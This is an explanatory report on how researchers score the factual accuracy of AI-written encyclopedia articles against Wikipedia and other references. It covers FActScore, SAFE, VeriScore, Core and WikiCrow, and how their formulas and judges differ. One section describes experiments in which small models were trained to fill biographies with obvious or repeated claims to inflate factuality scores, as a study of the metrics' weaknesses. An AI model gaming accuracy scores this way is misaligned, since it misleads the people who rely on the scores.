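# Measuring the factual accuracy of AI-written encyclopedia articles against human-edited references

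## What is measured and how the scores are defined

In an AI-written encyclopedia, a language model writes the articles instead of human editors. The best known is Grokipedia, which xAI put online in October 2025 with articles written by its model, Grok. Another is LLMpedia, a research project in which three families of models wrote about 1.3 million articles without looking anything up (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026).

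A million articles are too many to read, so researchers estimate their accuracy from samples. They compare what the sampled articles state with a reference corpus, which is a text that people have written and corrected, and report a percentage. In most studies, the reference corpus is Wikipedia. The percentage is easy to misread because the same article can score 70%, 87.5% or 90% depending on how researchers count and divide, even if no one has made a mistake.

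### Why the unit is a claim

Marking a whole article right or wrong hides how much of it is accurate. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a study of biographies written by language models, reports that the average ChatGPT biography contained about 35 separate facts, and that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supports with facts that it does not. The paper gives an example of two texts, one with two thirds of its facts supported and the other with a tenth. A rule that fails a text for any error gives both of them zero.

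Such a rule also gives longer texts worse scores, even when their claims are equally accurate. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a text of ten claims is free of errors about 82% of the time and a text of a hundred claims about 13% of the time. The choice of unit can also change which system ranks higher. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the claims by the model o3 were incorrect, against 12.9% for GPT-4o, but 22.0% of o3's answers had at least one major error, against 20.6% for GPT-4o.

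### Claims, evidence, verdicts

Most methods therefore work in three steps. The first splits the article into claims, each a checkable statement of a single fact. For example, the sentence "The Tarnhill Observatory opened in 1911 and housed the largest telescope in the county," from an invented article, yields two claims, one about the year and one about the telescope. Each claim has to name the observatory, since nobody can check "it opened in 1911" on its own. This step leaves out opinions. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a later scoring method, emphasizes this exclusion because no evidence can support or refute a simile or a piece of advice, and counting one as a claim lowers the score of a text that contains no error.

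In the second step, a program fetches evidence, such as the Wikipedia article on the subject or pages from a web search. Saeed and Razniewski search only for the subject's name, so the wording of the AI's article cannot affect which evidence is chosen. Song and colleagues search for each claim, which is more likely to find a page on the exact point but lets the article's wording affect the results.

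In the third step, a judge reads the claim next to the evidence and gives a verdict. The judge is either a person or, in any large study, a language model. The verdict is *supported* if the evidence states the claim or the claim follows directly from it, and *refuted* if the evidence contradicts the claim. Otherwise it is *unverifiable*, also called "insufficient", "inconclusive" or "not enough info". *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) was an early large-scale use of this scheme, in which annotators checked 185,445 claims against the introductions of Wikipedia articles.

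The difficult distinction is between refuted and unverifiable claims. If an AI article gives 1920 as a school's founding year and Wikipedia gives 1850, the claim counts as refuted, because a school has only one founding year. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", however, Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to answer "not enough info". Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, which most people would take as a refutation, but a person can hold two citizenships.

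Saeed and Razniewski instruct their judge to label a claim unverifiable, never refuted, if the evidence doesn't mention it. This is sensible for an obscure detail, but less obviously right for a case that Min and colleagues found. An AI biography of the actress Julia Faye listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among her notable films, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's page connected the two. Min and colleagues classed this as a contradiction by the page as a whole, because they thought Wikipedia would have mentioned the role if she had played it. Under Saeed and Razniewski's rule, the claim is unverifiable, so false claims of this kind are never counted as refuted.

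### Four rates from one article

Suppose the AI article on the Tarnhill Observatory contains ten claims. Wikipedia supports seven and refutes one, the opening year, which Wikipedia gives as 1921. It has no information on the other two, the name of the architect's teacher and the number of visitors in 1930. Let S, R and U be the numbers of supported, refuted and unverifiable claims, and N their total. Here S = 7, R = 1, U = 2 and N = 10.

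| Rate | Formula | Observatory article |
|---|---|---|
| Supported share | S ÷ N | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% |
| Precision among decided claims | S ÷ (S + R) | 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% |
| False-claim rate | R ÷ N | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% |
| Unverifiable rate | U ÷ N | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |

The supported share, the false-claim rate and the unverifiable rate add up to 100%. Precision among decided claims excludes unverifiable claims, so adding twenty more claims on which Wikipedia has no information would leave precision at 87.5% but lower the supported share to 7 in 30, or 23%.

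The LLMpedia website, presented in *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), shows verdicts on ten claims from its entry on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supports four of the claims, refutes none and leaves six open, so precision among decided claims is 100% and the supported share is 40%. When selected web pages replace Wikipedia as evidence, five of the six open claims are supported.

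Readers want to know what share of the claims are true. The four rates together give a range for this share, though no single rate measures it. If the reference is correct and the judge makes no mistakes, between seven and nine of the observatory claims are true, so the share is between 70% and 90%. The width of the range equals the unverifiable rate.

### Two labels, and two meanings of "precision"

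Many methods use only two labels. Min and colleagues use "supported" and "not-supported", and under their scheme 70% of the claims in the observatory article are supported and 30% are not. The label is accurate, but most readers will take "30% not supported" to mean that 30% of the claims are false, when Wikipedia contradicts only a third of those unsupported claims.

The misreading is worse for some material than for other material. Song and colleagues had annotators sort 320 claims into three classes, which gave 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. They then merged the last two classes into "unsupported", so only one in sixteen unsupported claims had evidence against it. Min and colleagues looked through 30 not-supported facts from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it answers. Of these, 13 were each contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia, 7 were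 cases like Julia Faye's film, and 3 were the annotators' own errors. The two samples probably differ because of their subjects. Min and colleagues chose people who have Wikipedia pages, so the page usually had something that could contradict a false claim, whereas the claims of Song and colleagues came from answers to many kinds of questions.

Automatic rejections are also less reliable than automatic acceptances. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested VeriScore against two people who labelled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where the two people agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

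A two-label scheme can also count ambiguous claims as true. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about the news, had fact-checkers mark a claim "false" only when there was clear evidence against it and "true" in all other cases. By that rule, the observatory article is 90% true.

Researchers use "precision" for two of the four rates. Min and colleagues define "factual precision" as S ÷ N, as does *FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on repairing errors in AI answers. Saeed and Razniewski define precision as S ÷ (S + R) and call S ÷ N the "true rate". They report a precision of 97.1% and a true rate of 68.4% on a random sample of LLMpedia articles. Only the 68.4% true rate is comparable with a FActScore result. From here on, this report uses *supported share* for S ÷ N and *precision among decided claims* for S ÷ (S + R), whatever the original paper calls them.

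### Averaging over many articles

A study can combine scores from many articles by averaging them or by pooling all the claims and calculating the share that is supported. If one article has 9 of its 10 claims supported and another has 16 of 40, averaging their scores of 90% and 40% gives 65%, while pooling their claims gives 25 of 50, or 50%. The average is the expected score of an article picked at random, and the pooled figure is the chance that a claim picked at random is supported. Long articles with low scores lower the pooled figure more than the average, because the average counts every article equally.

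Published results also differ depending on whether scores are averaged per article or claims are pooled. Amatya and colleagues had a small Llama model write biographies, and the average supported share per biography was 35.1%. The biographies contained on average 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6, so the pooled share was 43.5%. Part of the gap may arise because a response scores zero if the program extracts no claims from it. This rule had a large effect on the score of one model, which a training method called FAITH had led to answer in a word or so, usually without any claim to extract. On one set of prompts, its average was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% when they were excluded.

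Saeed and Razniewski score each article separately and then average the scores. They take at most ten claims from each article, and their audit covers 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects, so pooling the claims would hardly change the supported share. Pooling affects precision among decided claims more, because the number of decided claims varies from article to article. An article with one supported claim, one refuted and eight unverifiable has a precision of 50%, which counts as much in the average as the 100% of an article with ten supported claims. In the random sample, the averaged shares were 68.4% supported and 1.2% refuted. Dividing 68.4 by the sum of the two gives a precision of 98.3%, while the per-article average is 97.1%. The refuted share of decided claims is therefore 1.7% by the first method and 2.9% by the second.

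### Omissions, and the difference between supported and true

All four rates measure only what an article states, not what it leaves out. Min and colleagues print a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but recounts how she lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she regained it and became queen. Omission can even raise a score, since an article consisting of one supported sentence has a supported share of 100%.

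Fact coverage is the share of the reference article's facts that also appear in the AI-written article. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) split the Wikipedia article into facts and look for each one in the AI's text, scoring 1 if it is there and 0 if it is missing or contradicted. If Wikipedia's article on the observatory has 35 facts and the AI's article includes seven of them, fact coverage is 20%, compared with a supported share of 70%. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses a similar measure called "factual recall", but takes the facts from documents that a search returns for the question. Other studies, including the one by Song and colleagues, use a simpler substitute: the number of supported claims divided by a target number, capped at 1. This score measures whether an article has enough supported claims, but not whether they are the ones a reader needs.

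Subject coverage is the share of an AI encyclopedia's subjects that also have an article in the reference. Coverage of facts can be measured only for these subjects. Saeed and Razniewski found Wikipedia articles for 567 of the 1,000 subjects in their random sample, so the 68.4% supported share applies only to those 567.

Even for those subjects, "supported" means that the reference backs the claim, not necessarily that the claim is true. Min and colleagues deliberately define the score relative to a source that its users trust, rather than by whether a fact is true in some global sense. The score therefore depends on the source. Amatya and colleagues checked the same set of biographies twice, first against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. For the models that wrote at length, the share of supported claims was about twenty points lower when checked against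 Wikipedia.

The reference can also be wrong. When Min and colleagues looked into one of PerplexityAI's errors, they found that Wikipedia's coverage of the filmmaker Sajid Nadiadwala listed a single debut-director award for the film *Kick* in a table but "various" such awards in the running text. The AI's biography had the same wording as the running text, so a judge with only that Wikipedia sentence as evidence would have to mark the claim supported. An AI article that copied a whole Wikipedia page, mistakes included, would have a supported share of 100%. A high score therefore means little unless we also know how much wording the two texts share and how often Wikipedia is wrong.

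## FActScore and its successors, which check claims one by one

Most claim-by-claim audits of AI-written encyclopedias build on FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in May 2023. They tested InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which answered without searching the web, and PerplexityAI, which searched it first. Later researchers kept the three steps of splitting text into claims, finding evidence for each claim and judging whether the evidence supports it, but changed the parts that gave misleading results.

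### Biographies as test material

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements, and because Wikipedia covers people well. They drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and spread them across five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They asked each system to write a biography of each person. InstructGPT split the biographies into claims. Hired annotators then corrected the splits, merging claims in 34% of cases and dividing them further in 18%.

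Professional fact-checkers then checked every claim against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the material, and they agreed on 96% of the claims by InstructGPT, 90% of those by ChatGPT and 88% of those by PerplexityAI. Most disagreements were about claims that are debatable even with Wikipedia at hand. One example is the claim that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. Wikipedia's article on him has "inventor" in its title, but the metal detector he is known for existed decades before his patent.

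The share of supported claims was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. Newer models have since replaced all three systems, so two patterns in the data matter more for encyclopedias than the scores themselves. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure, and in all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were supported less often than those near the beginning. An audit that samples only famous subjects or opening paragraphs will therefore tend to give a higher score than an audit of the whole encyclopedia would.

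### One sentence from start to finish

One of the test biographies states that the performer Ylona Garcia appeared in three television shows, and spells out the name of the first. The sentence yields eight claims, paraphrased here:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia was on several television programmes | Supported |
| Garcia was on *ASAP* | Supported |
| The full name of *ASAP* is *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
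| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| Garcia was on *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

In the automatic version, a program splits Garcia's Wikipedia page into passages of at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For each of the eight claims, the program picks the five passages that best match the claim and puts them in front of it. It then adds the question "True or False?" and sends everything to the judge, whose answer is the verdict.

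The claim that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show is true, but the annotators labelled it irrelevant because it only elaborates on an appearance that Wikipedia doesn't support. Irrelevant claims still count in the total, so each unsupported appearance takes two claims off the sentence's score, which is 4 out of 8.

This rule had a large effect on the score of PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person. With refusals counted as a separate category, 64.9% of its output was supported, 11.1% was not supported and 14.8% was irrelevant. Without the irrelevant claims, its score would have been about 85% instead of 71.5%. More than half of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore came from irrelevant claims, which the score alone does not show.

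### Refusals and short answers

For a single answer, FActScore is simply the supported share. A system's score is the average over the questions that it answered:

FActScore = average of (S ÷ N) over all answers that are not refusals

FActScore does not penalise a system for declining to write about a person. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the time, and if each refusal had counted as zero, its score would have been 50.0% instead of 58.3%. InstructGPT almost never declined, so the published scores slightly favour ChatGPT. Similarly, an article missing from an encyclopedia does not lower the encyclopedia's share of supported claims.

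The original formula also had no penalty for short answers. According to a release note reproduced by Safety CLI, Min and colleagues later added one to their software, modelled on BLEU, an older score for machine translation. By default it applies to answers with fewer than ten claims. With a target of ten, BLEU's penalty would multiply the score of an answer with n claims by e^(1 − 10/n), so an answer with five claims, all supported, would score 37% instead of 100%. The software's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows that the program returns the score both with and without the penalty, so two studies that both report "FActScore" may have used different formulas.

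### How closely a program matches people

Annotators are too expensive for large audits, so Min and colleagues tested how close automatic judges come to the human scores. They reported an error of less than two percentage points, but only with the best judge for each system. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) repeated the test with four freely available models as judges. All scores below are for the same three sets of biographies.

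| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT without evidence | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA with passages and a second check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

Without evidence, ChatGPT accepted nearly everything. Even with evidence, PerplexityAI's biographies scored anywhere from 52.6% to 82.4% depending on the judge.

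A judge can match the human score while misjudging individual claims, because wrongly accepting ten claims and wrongly rejecting ten others leaves the supported share unchanged. On ChatGPT's biographies, the LLaMA judge's total was only 0.4 points off, while ChatGPT as judge was 6.8 points off. But ChatGPT was better at identifying unsupported claims, with an F1 of 80 against 70.5. (F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that were flagged.) ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, while LLaMA's errors in each direction cancelled out. This is fine for a percentage over thousands of claims, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the verdicts to find and correct particular errors.

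Changing the judge affects the scores much more than the rankings. Min and colleagues had twelve models write biographies of 500 other people and scored them with two automatic judges. Lage and Ostermann rescored ten of these models with a third set-up. GPT-4 scored 73.1%, 59.9% and 50.1% on the same texts under the three set-ups. The order of the ten models stayed the same, except that ChatGPT came slightly ahead of GPT-4 in one of the three rankings. FActScore is thus good evidence that Wikipedia supports a larger share of one system's claims than of another's, but much weaker evidence of how large either share is.

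### Evidence from the web, and a target length

Checking claims only against Wikipedia penalizes true ones that Wikipedia omits. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 ChatGPT claims about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. That is a modest share, but the sample is small, and all the people were well known enough to have a Wikipedia page.

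SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Jerry Wei and colleagues released in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. According to Song and colleagues, it splits the text with FActScore's instructions, rewrites each claim to make vague references explicit, and drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question. The original version used GPT-3.5 to judge the claims, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by language models.

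The choice of evidence seems to affect the level of the scores more than their order, so it may matter less for comparisons than one would expect. *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to be more accurate, replaced Google with Wikipedia as SAFE's source of evidence. The number of supported claims per answer correlated at 0.93 with the original SAFE's count, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. But two counts can correlate strongly even if one is always lower, which would fit the twenty-point gap that Amatya and colleagues found.

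SAFE also scores length. With P for the supported share and K for a target number of supported claims, the formula is:

- P = S ÷ N
- R = S ÷ K, but at most 1
- F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported

F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R, which lies closer to the lower of the two. The invented article on the Tarnhill Observatory has seven supported claims out of ten. With a target of 10, P and R are both 0.7 and the score is 70%. Raising the target to 35 for the same article lowers R to 0.2 and the score to 31%.

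The choice of K affects real scores just as much. *HalluLens* lists GPT-4 Turbo at 95.0 for K = 64 and 66.4 for K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest supported share in the comparison, 92.8%, but its F1@K was only 73.5 for K = 64 because it wrote less. F1@K prevents a one-sentence article from getting a perfect score, but it requires knowing how long an answer should be. That is harder for an encyclopedia than for a set of similar questions, since articles on a village and a world war need different lengths.

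### Opinions and claims that nobody can check

FActScore and SAFE split everything in a text into claims, including material that is neither true nor false. Song and colleagues found "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "I am 1000% better" among the claims SAFE extracted. They also found claims too vague or trivial to be worth checking, such as "3.2 is a number".

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Each must describe a single event or state and include the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extraction model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names. FActScore's claims sometimes kept the pronouns, as in "His notable film credits include *The Game*". Even a full name may not identify one person, so an article that merges two people with the same name can pass if each claim is true of one of them.

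Three people compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from the same texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. VeriScore also extracted about 0.03 claims per sentence from fiction and 2.08 from biographies, which is strong evidence that it separates factual from other prose. These results concern only the extraction of claims, and Song and colleagues tested separately whether VeriScore's verdicts are right.

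Many claims in that test remained inconclusive, some because they were too general. For example, one claim mentioned a systematic review on nicotine published in a certain journal in 2019 but didn't identify the review. In other cases, the search results covered each part of a claim but not the connection between the parts. Among the claims that all three annotators labelled, no inconclusive verdict was due to contradictory sources. VeriScore usually uses only two labels, which hides how many claims were inconclusive, but Saeed and Razniewski kept "inconclusive" as a third verdict for LLMpedia.

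Song and colleagues also found that a model's score on one kind of text does not reliably predict its score on another. Good results on biographies are therefore weak evidence that the same model's articles on other subjects, such as chemistry, are accurate.

### Fewer model calls

*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore is slow, taking about 100 seconds to check an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. Each check requires 60 calls: 14 to split the sentences, 23 to search and 23 to judge the claims. At that rate, checking a million articles of similar length one after another would take more than three years.

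VeriFastScore uses each sentence of an answer as a search query, then gives all the results and the full answer to a small model, which lists the claims and their verdicts in a single pass. The whole process is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. The model, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, needed training for this task. GPT-4o, given only instructions and a few examples, produced scores that correlated at 0.33 with VeriScore's.

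After training, VeriFastScore's scores had a correlation with VeriScore's of 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for the averages of whole systems. The verdicts on individual claims match less well. Out of every 100 claims that VeriScore extracts, VeriFastScore gives 66 the same verdict, gives about 18 a different one and misses 15. Because Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on VeriScore's output, the agreement shows how well it imitates VeriScore, including its errors. This may be good enough for comparing systems, but it would be hard to justify for deciding which sentences of an article to correct.

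The faster version also changes the formula. Song and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by K, whereas Rajendhran and colleagues divide the number of all claims by K, so false claims also help a text reach the target. With K = 10, the observatory article scores 70% by the first formula and 82% by the second. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5, sets K to the median number of supported claims instead of extracted claims. F1@K scores are comparable only if K is defined the same way.

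### Trivial and repeated claims

All these methods count a trivial claim as much as an important one. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that he is a human being would have a supported share of 100%. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model can exploit this. They trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, to write biographies full of either obvious statements or repetition. Its normal biographies had a FActScore of 54%, compared with 83% for the obvious ones and 78% for the repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, reached 82% after training on obvious statements. SAFE scores also rose, from 62% for the normal biographies to 85% for the obvious ones and 81% for the repetitive ones.

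Core filters claims between the splitting and judging steps. It first tests which claims imply others. It then weights each claim by how surprising it is, given facts that hold for any subject of that kind, such as "this person exists". The weight is −log p, where p is the estimated probability of the claim. A claim with a probability of 99% gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 4.6. Core then sends the judge only the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another and enough claims follow from the text.

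With Core, the normal biographies scored 50%, the obvious ones 36% and the repetitive ones 22%, which is a sensible order. GPT-2's obvious biographies fell to less than 1%. But Core also lowered the scores of ordinary answers to medical questions, from 83% to 71% under SAFE, so scores with Core cannot be compared with scores without it. The results also depend on another model's estimate of what is surprising.

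This problem can arise without cheating, because splitting text into claims can itself produce redundant ones. SAFE split a remark about Longwood House into four claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place" and ending with its rank among the world's Napoleonic museums. The sentence about Ylona Garcia likewise got credit for the claim that *ASAP* is a TV show.

### How finely to split

Core can also lower a score. Jiang and colleagues use the example of a statement that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969. It can be split into four claims: the full statement, the statement without the year, the statement without the year or the mission, and "Michael Collins was a pilot". If an article gave the wrong year, the last three claims would still be true, and the score would be 75%. Core would keep only the full statement, because it is the most informative claim,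 and the score would be zero.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) scores the parts of a claim separately but shows them to the judge together. The paper's example has two sentences: France is located in Europe, and as of 2026 it has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore extracts one claim from each sentence, so if only the year is wrong, the whole second claim fails and the score is 50%. TriQua treats the population as a core fact with two attached details, the year and the exclusion, and counts each separately. With France's location, that makes four parts, three of which are correct, so the score is 75%. Because the judge sees the parts together, it does not have to check the population figure without knowing its date.

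Liu and colleagues compared three ways of splitting text into claims on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled. With the largest Qwen model as judge, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 points per biography. The average error was 8.5 points for RefChecker, which splits everything into subject, relation and object, and 9.0 for VeriScore. When Liu and colleagues kept TriQua's claims but marked each one right or wrong as a whole, its error rose to 9.2 points. Scoring the parts of each claim separately therefore helps a little, but every method was still off by more than eight points on average.

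The methods extracted similar numbers of claims from biographies, which are easy to split, but very different numbers from 200 GPT-4 answers on subjects such as business, psychology and virology. RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims from these answers, VeriScore extracted 10,686, and TriQua extracted 10,032, or 15,216 counting parts separately and including duplicates. Liu and colleagues had no human accuracy labels for the answers, so nobody knows which method measures their accuracy best. An encyclopedia has far more articles on such subjects than a test set of biographies does.

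Short claims that come with their evidence are better judged whole than split. On ClearFacts, a collection of such claims, the same Qwen model reached an F1 of 86.2 when it judged each claim whole, 85.9 with TriQua, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker. With a smaller Qwen model the gap was wider, 87.6 for whole claims against 83.5 for split ones. *DecMetrics* (2025) also found a slight loss from splitting. The main reason is probably that a split claim passes only if every part passes. If a judge is right about 95% of true parts and its errors are independent, a true claim with four parts passes only about 81% of the time.

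The supported share counts each claim on its own, so it does not use this rule, and a long article cannot go to the judge as one claim anyway. The loss on short claims is therefore a reason not to split a sentence further than its content requires, but not a reason to keep articles whole. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) supports this view. It reports that a method that forced every claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) caused its largest losses by creating fragments too vague to check. Splitting each claim into as many facts as it contained avoided this problem.

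### Missing evidence or misread evidence

When an automatic check gives a wrong verdict, either the search missed the evidence or the judge misread it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) separated these two causes using 293 claims with known labels: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which contains claims written to mislead fact-checking systems, and 100 from AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims. The judge was a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters.

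In the first test, the program searched small collections of passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, so the search could hardly fail. It made a single search for each claim, and the final verdict was wrong for 78 of the 293 claims:

| What happened | Errors |
|---|---|
| Complete evidence reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 |
| The program found the evidence but left part of it out | 2 |
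| The program failed to produce a valid answer | 4 |
| The correct label was "not enough information" | 16 |

One of the 56 concerned a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge had a passage that plainly refuted the claim, and its written reasoning reached that conclusion, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it.

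The system often answered "not enough information" when the judge had complete evidence for a definite verdict. Of these 33 cases, the judge withheld a verdict in 15, and safety rules overrode its verdict in 18. The judge often required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For instance, when the evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, the judge did not treat this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. Some of the safety rules were crude. One treated the noun "states" in a claim about Nigerian revenue as a verb of speech and blocked the verdict because no source established who had said what.

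In the second test, the program had to search all of Wikipedia, or the archived web pages for AVeriTeC. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The search missed the evidence for some Wikipedia claims, but the number of errors on claims with known evidence stayed at 27. Nearly all of the additional errors were on claims that the annotators had labelled "not enough information". The program got 49 of these 65 right in the small collections but only 14 in the full Wikipedia, because it found pages on the subject and declared the claim supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of these verdicts were justified and the old labels wrong. Either way, the unverifiable rate depends heavily on how much related text the judge sees.

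More searching did not help much. In the full collections, an agent that chose its own searches needed eight to eleven model calls per claim, while a single search needed about one. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54.2% of the time and the single search 55.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave the same evidence to ten judges. Of the 215 claims that annotators had labelled as supported or refuted, between 17 (8%) and 82 (38%) ended as "not enough information", depending on the judge. Larger models did not consistently have fewer such cases. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had the fewest, 17, while a related 122-billion-parameter model had 28. Nobody had confirmed that the evidence was complete here, so some of these verdicts may have been justified. But all ten judges had the same evidence, so the differences between them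 come from the judges and the rules applied to their answers.

When Pavlíček and colleagues reran the single search on the small collections, the judge changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims, although its input was the same for every claim. The number of correct verdicts in each of the three sets changed by only one. Single verdicts are probably also unstable for encyclopedia articles, but the error rates do not carry over, because the claims are short, were written by people, and had been used while developing the system.

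## WikiCrow and Wikipedia graded blind by experts

A score that takes Wikipedia as its reference can't show whether Wikipedia is accurate. In 2024, FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds AI tools for biology, had its system WikiCrow write articles about human genes. Four outside researchers then graded statements from these articles and from Wikipedia without knowing which was which. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) report in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* that the cited sources supported 83.0% of WikiCrow's statements and 61.5% of Wikipedia's.

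### How WikiCrow writes an article

WikiCrow uses PaperQA2, an agent (a language model that chooses its own next step) that searches scientific papers. PaperQA2 writes sections on each gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance.

For each section, the agent runs a keyword search, fetches papers and splits them into passages. A language model summarises the 25 passages that best match the request, scores their relevance and notes which gene each one is about, because earlier versions confused genes. The agent can then search again or follow the citations of the most relevant papers. Finally, a model writes the section from the best summaries and adds citations. Because it works from the summaries rather than the papers, a mistake in a summary can end up in the article.

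GPT-4-Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken, ran the agent and wrote each article's overview. An article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average. WikiCrow's articles averaged 1,219 words, compared with 890 for the Wikipedia articles on the same genes.

### Sampling and blinding

By FutureHouse's count, 3,639 of the 19,255 human protein-coding genes had a Wikipedia article that was more than a stub, Wikipedia's term for a very short, incomplete article. Skarlinski and colleagues drew 300 of these genes at random and sampled 500 statements from their Wikipedia articles. The statements covered 240 genes, and WikiCrow wrote an article on each. The researchers then paired each Wikipedia statement with a random WikiCrow statement about the same gene, so that neither encyclopedia was graded on easier genes.

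Skarlinski and colleagues removed the formatting, replaced the citations with random numbers and shuffled the statements. Each grader got a list of 200 statements to grade in order. Grades given out of order were discarded, so graders could not earn more by picking the easy statements. This left 375 grades, 189 for WikiCrow and 186 for Wikipedia.

Graders may still have guessed where some statements came from. They could follow links to the cited sources, and WikiCrow cites only papers, so a link to a database or a textbook indicated that the statement came from Wikipedia. WikiCrow's style may also have been recognisable. In the paper's sample article, the gene FAM83H "plays a crucial role", a phrase that language models use often. Skarlinski and colleagues do not report asking the graders to guess the source of each statement, which would have shown how well the blinding worked.

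### What counted as correct

Graders opened each statement's cited sources and judged whether the statement was correct according to them. A true statement failed if its source did not contain the information, even if another paper did. Graders could pass background information that any undergraduate biology student would know. They could also pass a fact linked to a database if the fact appeared on the linked page, but not if the reader had to run a query and assemble the answer. They excluded statements whose sources they could not obtain and text that made no biological claim, such as the opening words of a list.

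A "statement" in this test often contains more than one claim. Skarlinski and colleagues split WikiCrow's text at each citation or paragraph break. In the FAM83H article, the first citation in the section on interactions comes after three sentences, so all three count as one statement. If the cited paper doesn't support one of them, the whole statement fails. Longer statements are therefore more likely to fail, just as longer articles are when a single error fails the whole article.

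The results are therefore not comparable with FActScore results. The comparison between WikiCrow and Wikipedia would also be unfair if one had longer statements, and the paper gives the average length of articles but not of statements.

### Results

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements graded | 189 | 186 |
| Valid statements | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
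| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Supported, among cited statements | 86.1% | 71.2% |

WikiCrow leads Wikipedia in supported statements by 21.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 31 points. Chance is a poor explanation for the lead, but its size is uncertain. The interval should probably be a little wider, because some statements came from the same article and some of the 375 grades may be repeat grades of the same statement.

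Two or more graders judged 40 of the statements, and they agreed on 31 (78%). Graders passed about 72% of the valid statements, and two people who passed that share at random would agree about 60% of the time, so individual grades are not very reliable. But if the blinding worked, the graders' mistakes should affect both encyclopedias alike, which would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

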